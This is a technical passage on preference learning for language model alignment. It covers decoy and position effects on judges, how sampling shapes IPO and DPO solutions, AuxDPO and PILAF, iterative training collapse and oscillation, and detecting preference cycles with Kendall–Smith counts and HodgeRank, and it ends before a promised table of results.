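Everything so far relies on Luce's axiom, which people violate. The best-known violation is the attraction or decoy effect, which Huber and colleagues reported in 1982. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as a reversal of the choice between two options after the addition of a third that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other. Suppose judges slightly prefer the carpet answer A, which is short, to B, which is a page long. If we add another page-long answer with a mistake in it, B is plainly better than the new answer, and some judges may switch to B. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the compromise effect, in which an extreme third option makes one of the original two look like a middle course, and more people choose it.

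*DeepHalo* (2026) writes such effects as additions to a response's score that depend on the rest of the set $S$:

$$u_j(S)=v_j(\varnothing)+\sum_{k}v_j(\{k\})+\sum_{k<l}v_j(\{k,l\})+\dots$$

Plackett–Luce keeps only the first term, the response's own score. If a decoy $k$ helps response $j$, then $v_j(\{k\})$ is positive. Eight responses have 56 of these single-neighbour terms, compared with seven free scores. If judges always choose from the same eight responses, their first choices aren't enough to separate a response's own score from the influence of its neighbours.

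Language models also break the axiom, though not always in the same direction. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added one option at a time to questions for Jev, a hosted model that picks from a list. On a set of bank customers' queries, most kinds of added option changed the top choice for 5–6% of queries, and a near-copy of an existing option changed it for 15%. On contested queries, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, the opposite of the attraction effect. When the new option was listed last, this moved the log-odds by about 0.1 towards the right answer, enough to turn a 50% chance of choosing it into 52.5%. An error of 0.1 in a learned score gap has a larger effect in training, where it multiplies the trained policy's odds by 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$.

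Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, compared a decision model's choices from long lists with its choices between pairs. In 22–38% of its errors on the longest lists, the model chose the right option in every pairwise question. Splitting those list choices into pairs would therefore produce preferences that the same model contradicts when it is shown only the pair.

Both studies used questions with a correct answer, and the effect may be larger or smaller when a judge weighs tone against detail. A developer can check this with the test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), in which the judge ranks A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions. The developer then counts how often the order of A and B flips.

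Adding a third response can reverse which of the first two responses RLHF favors, even when no judge changes their mind about those two. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF on two options gave nearly all the probability to the one that most people preferred. With a third option in the comparisons, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the other of the original two.

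### Tired judges and long lists

Judges also get worse at ranking as the set grows. Zhu and colleagues therefore restrict their theory to small sets. They cite Saaty and Ozdemir, who recommended in 2003 comparing no more than seven options at a time, fewer than in the largest InstructGPT rankings.

A little inattention can cancel the benefit of a bigger set. Suppose reading eight responses tires a labeler enough that each score gap counts for only 60% of its true size. A response that is two points better than another then ranks above it 77% of the time instead of 88%. When scores are close, the information in the ranking falls to 36%, the square of 60%, so ranking eight responses gives as much information as 3.8 independent verdicts, the same as a careful ranking of four. The fitted scores are also too close together, and collecting more rankings from tired labelers won't correct that.

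Language-model judges don't tire, but the order of a list affects them more as the list gets longer. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) asked a model to rank films and measured how consistent its rankings were when the films were reordered. The consistency score was 0.67 for 10 films, 0.55 for 20 and 0.47 for 30. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked earlier options more often as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The pattern remained when the numbering was reversed, so the models were responding to position rather than low numbers. These lists are longer than most preference rankings, so the drop in consistency between four responses and eight could be much smaller.

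Balancing positions on average doesn't fully correct for position bias. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that a model can show little overall favour for any position and still reverse its preference between two items when the input order changes. It may be better to have the judge rank the way Plackett–Luce describes, by choosing the best response, removing it from the list and repeating. When the model in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* ranked films this way, its consistency was 0.75 for 10 films and stayed stable as the list grew. Ranking eight responses this way takes seven calls to the judge instead of one.

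## How uneven sampling shifts the learned preference

Developers usually sample the responses for a comparison set from a model, so responses that the model writes often also appear often in the labels. The sampling distribution $\mu$ gives each response's share of the samples. If A makes up 40% of the samples and C 10%, then $\mu_A=0.4$ and $\mu_C=0.1$. When developers draw both responses in a pair independently from $\mu$, the share of comparisons between A and C is proportional to $\mu_A\mu_C$.

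Sampling frequencies affect only the noise in the learned scores if verdicts follow Bradley–Terry and the model being trained can express the true scores. Otherwise, they can also shift the scores themselves.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's solution is the same for every sampling distribution $\mu$ exactly when the true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, provided the policy can give each response any probability. To see why Bradley–Terry is necessary, suppose that DPO reached the same solution for every $\mu$. Since $\mu$ could put almost all its weight on A and B, that solution has to match the true A–B win rate. The same holds for every other pair, so one set of scores must match all the win rates at once, which is the definition of Bradley–Terry.

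A dataset can satisfy the Bradley–Terry model even if no judge has scores for the responses in mind. Pukdee and colleagues show that a dataset does so whenever the winners and losers for each prompt come independently from two separate sources, as in Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO. If a large model supplies the winners and a small model the losers, the fitted score measures how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one, whether or not it is a better answer.

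### IPO and the average win rate

IPO makes the effect of $\mu$ easy to see because its solution has a simple formula. Give each response the score that DPO also uses, $\theta_i=\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$. For a pair with score gap $\Delta=\theta_i-\theta_j$, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$P_{ij}\left(\Delta-\tfrac12\right)^2+(1-P_{ij})\left(\Delta+\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

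which is smallest at $\Delta=P_{ij}-\tfrac12$. Three responses give three such targets but have only two free gaps, so the loss usually has to compromise, with each pair weighted by $\mu_i\mu_j$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_j\mu_j(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\sum_j\mu_j\left(P_{ij}-\tfrac12\right).$$

Each score therefore equals $\sum_j P_{ij}\mu_j$ plus a constant that is the same for every response, and the policy is

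$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref},i}\;e^{(P\mu)_i/\beta}.$$

(Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here, so their exponent is $\beta P\mu$.) $(P\mu)_i$ is response $i$'s average win rate against opponents drawn from $\mu$, where drawing response $i$ itself counts as half a win. The IPO solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the average win rate in place of the reward.

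Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 90%. A beats both others, so it seems like the obvious favourite. The table shows what each method learns from unlimited labels at $\beta=0.2$, starting from a reference model that produces all three equally often.

| Sampling of A, B, C | Average win rates | IPO policy | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.567, 0.600, 0.333 | 40.1%, 47.4%, 12.5% | 32.5%, 67.3%, 0.2% |
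| 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.560, 0.500, 0.260 | 50.9%, 37.7%, 11.4% | 77.5%, 22.4%, 0.1% |

Equal sampling puts B first because B beats C far more often than A does. A's lead over B in average win rate is $0.1 - 0.4\mu_C$, where $\mu_C$ is C's share of the samples, so A comes first only if C makes up less than a quarter of them. A developer who adds copies of the weakest answer can therefore change which of the two better answers the model prefers.

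DPO's top-ranked response changes at the same point as IPO's. DPO's solution makes each response's average fitted win rate equal its average observed win rate, so it puts the scores in the same order as IPO does. But DPO measures gaps between responses in log-odds, which are larger numbers than differences in win rate, so the same change in sampling moves its policy much further.

Putting B first can be reasonable, since a developer might value a response that wins by a wide margin. When all opponents are equally common, the average win rate is the Borda score, a long-established voting rule. But many developers get $\mu$ by default from whichever model generated the data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which equal sampling reverses the top two responses because judges pay different amounts of attention to different pairs. The fitted order then doesn't reflect what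 judges would prefer if they read carefully.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far a method's average utility can fall below the best achievable when people have different preferences. For RLHF, this shortfall has no upper limit unless the comparison pairs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### When the ranking is safe

Suppose instead that judges prefer A to C 90% of the time, and prefer A to B and B to C 60% of the time. A's average win rate now exceeds B's by $0.1+0.2\mu_C$, which is positive for every $\mu$. These preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that for any three ranked responses, judges prefer the first to the third at least as often as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. A better response then does at least as well as a worse one against every possible opponent, so no mix of opponents can reverse the order of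 their average win rates.

Chen and colleagues prove that IPO ranks responses in the right order for every sampling distribution $\mu$ if preferences are strongly transitive, as Bradley–Terry preferences always are. When the reference model is uneven, this ranking is by how much training raises each response's probability relative to the reference. With Bradley–Terry preferences, the gaps between responses still depend on $\mu$ under IPO but not under DPO.

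A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other head to head. Without strong transitivity, for any sampling distribution $\mu$ chosen in advance, some set of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO fails to rank first. Suppose response 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, while each of the rest almost always beats those numbered after it. If nearly all the samples are copies of the last response, IPO ranks response 1 second to last, because every response in between beats the last one more often than response 1 does.

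A developer who already knows the preferences can always choose a $\mu$ that ranks a Condorcet winner first, if one exists, by sampling that response almost all the time. The winner's average win rate is then close to one half, since it is mostly compared with itself, and every other response falls below one half because it is mostly compared with the winner. A similar result holds when the preferences contain cycles. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it, and some $\mu$ gives every member a higher score than any outsider.

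Getting the whole order right is harder, and for some transitive preferences no $\mu$ achieves it. For example, ranking A above B may require weak opponents to be rare, while ranking C above D requires them to be common. Choosing $\mu$ to suit the preferences is also difficult in practice, because the developer is collecting labels to learn those preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first but leave the method to later work. They also note that good models and human writers already produce better responses more often, which shifts $\mu$ in a helpful direction.

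### How sampling sharpens a policy

Even when sampling doesn't change the order in which the policy ranks responses, it affects how strongly the policy favours the top ones. Suppose judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is one point above B's, and C's is four points below B's. Judges prefer A to C 99.3% of the time and B to C 98.2% of the time, so comparisons with C barely separate A from B. At $\beta=0.2$, a policy trained with IPO favours A over B by 1.2 to 1 if 90% of the samples are C, and by 2.8 to 1 if only 10% are. A policy trained with DPO favours A over B by 148 to 1 in both cases.

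Chen and colleagues give general conditions for this sharpening. Preferences must be strongly transitive, and A's advantage over B must be concentrated on strong opponents, meaning that for every $m$, A's average advantage against the top $m$ responses is at least its average against all of them. Under these conditions, shifting samples toward higher-ranked responses widens the gap between A and B.

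The conditions hold for Bradley–Terry preferences if a few good responses score well above a long tail of bad ones. If $H$ of the $K$ responses are good and the rest score at least $\delta$ points lower, it is enough for $\delta$ to exceed about 2.1 and for the good responses to be at least $8(H/K+e^{-\delta})$ points apart. For 20 good responses out of 10,000 and a tail six points lower, the minimum gap is only 0.036 points. Samples from a capable model contain relatively few bad responses, so using these samples as opponents makes IPO separate the good responses more clearly but also makes the policy less varied.

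The direction of the shift depends on the judge. For the judges who prefer A to C 90% of the time and split the other pairs 60–40, A outperforms B by the widest margin when each is compared with C, the weakest option. Sampling C less often therefore narrows A's lead over B.

The DPO version of the result is weaker. It shows only that small changes in $\mu$, towards even sampling or towards the lowest-scored response, reduce a weighted sum of the gaps. The proof drops terms that are negligible only if the gaps are large. The result also can't apply when verdicts follow Bradley–Terry exactly, because DPO's solution then doesn't depend on $\mu$.

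### When the policy can't express the scores

The discussion so far assumes that the policy can give each response any probability. A real language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects many others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited verdicts that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. If the policy can't match every win probability, the number of verdicts on each pair determines how the errors are spread across pairs.

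Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $t$ and produces A, B and C in proportion to $e^{-t}$, $e^{t}$ and 1, so it can't make both A and B more likely. Judges prefer B to C 73% of the time. If nearly all the labels compare these two, the policy can match that rate only by increasing $t$, which makes A less likely. The table gives the results at $\beta=1$.

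| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on B–C | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal labels on all pairs | 48.1% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on A–B | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the correct scores | 66.4% | 9.1% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO leaves the model worse than it was before training, even though every label came from a judge who prefers A. The reference model produces all three responses equally often, so the failure doesn't come from a response it rarely writes. RLHF avoids this failure because a separate reward model can learn all three scores before policy training requires a compromise.

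Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implied score of each response in the dataset. These extra numbers absorb the part of the true scores that the policy can't express. Left unrestricted, they could explain all the labels and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so AuxDPO penalises any combination of them that would change the best policy if it were added to the reward. Near the reference model, this means penalising

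$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big\|^2,$$

where $\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ records how each of the policy's parameters affects the response's log-probability.

In the three-response example, the penalty lets the extra numbers raise A and B by equal amounts and change C freely, so only $t$ can explain why judges prefer A to B. AuxDPO gives A 50.6% whichever pair has the most labels, as long as the labels link all three responses. RLHF gives A 66.4%. The results differ because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference.

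Gopalan and colleagues also trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the preferred or correct response a higher score than the alternative. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 comparisons. They also had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, before and after training on UltraFeedback. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. The experiments didn't vary the pair counts, so they don't show how much of AuxDPO's gain comes from removing the dependence on sampling.

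RLHF can do worse than DPO when its reward model is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is. In small experiments with GPT-2-large on a safety dataset, RLHF did better when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and online DPO did better when they instead trained only the last layers of the reward model.

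They also give a reason to expect trouble more often with DPO's policy than with a reward model. The reward model only needs to score finished responses, while the policy has to choose each word based on how good the rest of the response is likely to be, which is harder to represent in a network of the same size.

### Sampling to correct the gradient

DPO's sampling can also be inefficient when its final solution would be right. For a pair with true score gap $\Delta^*$ and current implied gap $\Delta$, the training gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)$, the error in the win probability. The error that matters for the policy's objective is $\Delta^*-\Delta$, the error in the score. When the two gaps are close,

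$$\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)\;\approx\;p(1-p)\,(\Delta^*-\Delta),\qquad p=\sigma(\Delta).$$

This factor also limits how much information a verdict gives about a score gap. Here it shrinks the gradient for any pair for which the policy predicts a one-sided preference.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct for this by sampling one-sided pairs more often. The required weight is

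$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}=2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}.$$

PILAF sometimes draws both responses from the current policy $\pi$, which gives the constant 2. Otherwise, it draws one response from an optimistic version of the policy, proportional to $\pi e^{r}$, and the other from a pessimistic version, proportional to $\pi e^{-r}$, where $r$ is DPO's implied score. These pairs give the two exponentials. With a suitable weight on each prompt, DPO's gradient then points in the direction that most increases the true objective, apart from an error that depends on the square of $\Delta^*-\Delta$.

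The practical version uses each kind of draw half the time and builds the two altered policies one word at a time. The optimistic policy multiplies the current model's raw word scores by $1+\beta$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the reference model's scores. The pessimistic policy multiplies the current model's scores by $1-\beta$ and adds $\beta$ times the reference model's. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as usual, because half the pairs need both models, but each pair still needs only one verdict.

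Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF prompts at $\beta=0.1$. They collected a new dataset for each round of the iterative runs and new labels at every step of the online runs. The table gives each policy's final reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

| How each pair was sampled | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Online: reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
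| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implied score | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings and the best balance of reward against KL. In the iterative runs, it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. A reward model judged the comparisons, following Bradley–Terry exactly. The experiment therefore shows that PILAF learns efficiently from a consistent judge, but it doesn't test whether PILAF reduces the bias that arises when a single score can't describe a judge's preferences.

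PILAF doesn't reliably fix a restricted policy either. Its correction is accurate only when the implied gaps are close to the true ones, and a policy that can't express the true scores may never get close. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO with PILAF does no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF. When the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, ordinary DPO and RLHF perform equally well, but online DPO can beat both because it fits the scores on the responses that the current policy produces.

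### When the model supplies the next comparisons

Many developers repeat the whole process. They train a model, use it to generate new responses, collect verdicts on those, and train again, sometimes with the latest model as the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this loop with two settings between 0 and 1. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of responses that come from the latest policy instead of a fixed source $\pi_0$. The second, $\alpha$, is how far the reference model follows the latest policy. For IPO, each round gives

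$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,e^{P\mu_t/\beta},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0 .$$

Repeated rounds of sampling and training can correct a wrong initial ranking. In the earlier example, the judges prefer A to both other responses, but training on their comparisons under equal sampling ranks B first. With $\beta=0.2$ and a fixed reference, the policy after the first round produces C only 12.5% of the time. If the second round samples entirely from that policy, C is rare enough for A to overtake B, by 50% to 39%. The policy soon settles at about 48% A, 38% B and 14% C.

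Cycles can prevent the loop from settling. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and the initial policy, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are all close to or equal to an even three-way split. If A becomes slightly more common, C gains in the next round because it beats A. B then gains because it beats C, and so on round the circle. Each round rotates the imbalance in this way and also changes its size. The imbalance grows, and the policy never settles, if

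$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1 .$$

For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, because a small change in a win rate near 50% changes the log-odds by four times as much. The table applies both conditions to judges who prefer each response to the next one two-thirds of the time, with the latest policy generating every new response.

| How far the reference follows the policy ($\alpha$) | IPO oscillates if $\beta$ is below | DPO oscillates if $\beta$ is below |
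|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 1 | any value | any value |

At the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, DPO would oscillate even with a fixed reference, because $\beta$ is below the stability threshold of 0.38. Taking only a quarter of the responses from the latest policy would lower the threshold to just under 0.10, making the even split stable again.

Consistent preferences cause a different problem. Suppose A's average win rate is higher than B's by $g$ in every round. Each update adds $g/\beta$ to the log-odds of A over B and carries forward a share $\alpha$ of what earlier rounds added. The total approaches

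$$\frac{g}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

above the reference model's log-odds. Setting $\alpha=0.9$ therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. With $g=0.1$, $\beta=0.2$ and an even reference, the policy favours A by 1.6 to 1 if $\alpha=0$ and by 148 to 1 if $\alpha=0.9$. If $\alpha=1$, the odds grow without limit.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity, the policy collapses onto the top response when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the policy can still come very close to collapse. They prove similar results for DPO, and list heavier use of the latest policy's responses as one cause of collapse. The IPO update shows that this cause isn't necessary, because if the reference always follows the policy, the log-odds keep growing even when every opponent comes from a fixed dataset. A developer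 who wants varied responses should therefore keep some weight on a fixed reference as well as mixing in older data.

IPO is certain to settle on a single policy, from any starting point and for any preferences, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|<1,$$

where $\|P-\tfrac12\|$ is the largest singular value of the preference matrix after subtracting one half from every entry. It is zero if all verdicts are coin flips and grows as they become more decisive. The condition is safe but strict. For eight responses in a clear order, with nearly certain verdicts, the value is about 2.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the guarantee then allows at most 8% of responses to come from the latest policy, even with a fixed reference and no cycles at all. It also doesn't rule out a policy that settles close to collapse.

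To see whether these patterns appear with less tidy preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they picked one of the five qualities at random and turned the difference in ratings on that quality into a win probability. They kept the 4,924 resulting matrices that were strongly transitive and the 118 that contained cycles. The cycles come partly from switching qualities between pairs, so 118 isn't an estimate of how often human judges have cyclic preferences.

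They then applied the IPO formula to each matrix for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. On the cyclic matrices, raising either $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased the average size of the oscillations, although some matrices oscillated much more than others at the same settings. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either one drove the policies towards a single response. In further runs on one matrix of each type, they replaced the exact win probabilities with estimates from five simulated verdicts per pair. Convergence, collapse and oscillation all still occurred, but when the policy collapsed or oscillated strongly, the timing and size of the changes varied considerably between sets of verdicts.

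## Detecting cycles in preferences

Cycles can keep repeated training from settling, so a developer needs to know whether a judge's preferences really contain any. Three processes can produce verdicts in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A single judge can produce a cycle by using different qualities to decide different comparisons. Suppose three answers about carpet, A, B and C, run from shortest to longest and from least to most accurate. A and B are about equally accurate, as are B and C, but C is plainly more accurate than A. If the judge picks the shorter answer when accuracy is about equal and the more accurate one otherwise, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, however often the comparisons are repeated. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people choose between gambles in this way when neighbouring gambles differ only slightly in their chance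 of winning.

Combining fixed criteria by vote can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on language models, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It tried every set of three measures from a list of six, so it had many chances to find a cycle.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent, as with the three labelers whose rankings were rotations of each other. Random error can also make preferences with a clear order look cyclic. Collecting more labels removes random error, but not cycles that come from combining people's preferences or from one person's own preferences. To tell these two apart, the developer needs to record who gave each label and have the same people label all three pairs.

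### How noise imitates a cycle

Suppose preferences follow Bradley–Terry, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. A then beats C 90% of the time. With one verdict on each pair, the chance of an apparent cycle is

$$0.75\times0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.25\times0.90=0.1125.$$

Such triples look cyclic 11.25% of the time. If every verdict were a coin flip, the rate would be 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

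The two products in the sum are equal for any Bradley–Terry preferences, so noise produces cycles in both directions equally often. With the three rotated rankings and a randomly chosen labeler for each verdict, the cycle runs one way 29.6% of the time and the other way 3.7%, a ratio of 8 to 1. Such an imbalance rules out Bradley–Terry but doesn't prove that the underlying preferences form a cycle, because the 60–60–90 judges, whose preferences have no cycle, would produce a ratio of 4 to 1.

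A developer can't detect this imbalance from one verdict per pair. The table shows how often the preferences among three responses appear to form a cycle when the developer collects 11 independent verdicts on each pair and uses the majority verdict.

| True preferences | One verdict per pair | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear order (75%, 75%, 90%) | 11.25% | 0.15% |
| Real cycle (each wins two-thirds of the time) | 33% | 68% |
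| All three equally good | 25% | 25% |

Repeating comparisons distinguishes a clear order from a real cycle, but it doesn't resolve ties. A set with many near-equal responses will keep producing majority cycles, so the developer should also check how far each win rate is from one half. In the table's real cycle, each pair needs about 32 verdicts before a win rate of two-thirds is two standard errors above one half.

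Repeated comparisons also need to vary details that shouldn't affect the verdict. A language model with its sampling randomness turned off gives almost the same answer every time, so a mistake can look like a firm preference. Swapping the order of the responses and rewording the question expose some of these mistakes.

### Which designs can show a cycle

Stars, chains and single-elimination brackets contain no triangles, so they can't reveal a cycle. For eight responses, each design compares seven pairs, and eight scores have seven independent differences. Any win rates strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be fitted exactly by some set of scores, with no additional comparisons to test the fit.

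A design can include many pairs without any triangles, meaning sets of three answers that have all been compared with each other. If a developer compares each of four answers from an old model with each of four from a new one, judges see 16 of the 28 possible pairs. There are no triangles, because any three answers include two from the same model, and those two were never compared. The design can still reveal longer cycles. For example, if A and B come from the old model and E and F from the new one, judges might find that A beats E, E beats B, B beats F and F beats A. If they then compared A with B, either preference would complete a cycle of three. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that if every pair has a majority winner, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Checking triples is therefore enough when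 judges have compared every pair.

If the developer picks each pair independently with probability $p$, all three pairs in a triple are present with probability $p^3$. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability to estimate cycle rates from partial data. At $p=0.4$, 6.4% of triples are complete on average, which is about 1.3 million triples for 500 items but fewer than four for eight responses.

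A labeler who ranks eight responses in one list can't express a cycle, and neither can a judge who gives each response a score. Cycles can appear in this data only when the developer combines several people's answers.

### Counting cyclic triples

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a simple way to count cycles in 1940. It requires one winner for each pair. If response $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among $n$ responses is

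$$T=\binom n3-\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two. A response with $s_i$ wins beats both others in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples, so the sum is the number of triples without a cycle.

Suppose the eight carpet responses win 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. The number of triples without a cycle is 15 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 50, so six of the 56 triples are cyclic. Coin flips would produce 14 cyclic triples on average, and eight responses can have at most 20. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles, is found by dividing the number of cyclic triples by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1. Here it is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

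A judge who always picks the longer answer scores a perfect 1, so a high coefficient doesn't show that the judge is accurate. It also doesn't show that the judge would give the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters decide which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients should get care first. Llama-3-8B had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B's rankings changed least between runs.

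Their paper also reports that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, whereas in their Bradley–Terry simulations it shrank towards zero. This contrast is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry than it seems. They varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of the same data, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, regardless of the judge. In the simulations, however, each new item widened the range of quality, so most triples became easy to order.

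### Splitting preferences into scores and circles

Counting winners ignores how strong each preference is. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method now called HodgeRank that uses the margins. Let $X_{ij}$ be the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$. HodgeRank finds the scores $s$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\big(X_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2,$$

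where $w_{ij}$ is the number of verdicts on the pair. The fitted gaps are the score-like part of the preferences, and whatever remains is circular. For three responses, the circular part depends on the sum round the triangle, called the curl:

$$X_{AB}+X_{BC}+X_{CA}.$$

For the 60–60–90 judges the curl is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.39. With equal numbers of verdicts, each pair takes a third of it:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
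|---|---|---|---|
| Observed log-odds | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Score-like part | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| Circular part | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.46 |

The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so the developer can report each part's share of that total. The circular part makes up 12% here, even though these preferences have a clear order, and 100% for the three rotated rankings.

If each $X_{ij}$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the curl is 3 or −3 for a cyclic triple and 1 or −1 for a consistent one. HodgeRank therefore extends Kendall and Smith's count to preferences of different strengths and to incomplete designs. In an incomplete design, the circular part splits further into a part that appears in triangles where all three pairs were compared and a harmonic part that appears only in longer loops. In the design that compares four old answers with four new ones, the whole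 circular part is harmonic.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the ranking is roughly right but the order of close neighbours isn't reliable. Noise has to be ruled out first, because it can also make preferences look circular. Suppose judges compare all pairs of eight equally good responses equally often. The log-odds for the 28 pairs can vary in 28 independent ways, and scores can account for only 7 of them, so about three-quarters of the noise ends up in the circular part.

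### Do more responses make cycles inevitable?

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that scores can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. (They assume no ties, and ask only that the preferred response have the higher score, which is much less than Bradley–Terry requires.) They then show that with $n$ responses and at least three labelers,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\;\ge\;1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

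for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The theorem assumes that each labeler has a strict ranking of all the responses and that these rankings are independent random draws. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula, with every response's weight between two fixed limits. The constants in that version depend on the limits and on the number of labelers.

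The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. If three labelers rank at random, any given triple has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic. When the responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, and the chance that none is cyclic is 89% for eight responses, 15% for 100 and 0.3% for 300. Counting the triples that cut across groups can only make a cycle more likely.

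Under the paper's assumptions, a reward model can represent the whole population perfectly, because Plackett–Luce win rates obey Bradley–Terry. The assumptions therefore don't support the paper's broad conclusion that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. The cycles appear only in the majority votes of a limited panel, and they come from sampling error. If three labelers each rank the responses with win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, the majority is cyclic only 0.8% of the time, and this rate approaches zero as the panel grows. The exception is when all rankings are equally likely, because every pair is then tied in the population and no panel can determine the order.

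Having at least one cycle is also a weak condition when there are many triples. Pokharel and colleagues prove that with equally spaced Bradley–Terry scores and one verdict per pair, the expected number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to $n$. The total number of triples grows as $n^3$, so cyclic triples become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the total.

Measured rates show the same gap between having at least one cycle and having many. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents in pairs, querying each pair three times. The table gives their results for coherence.

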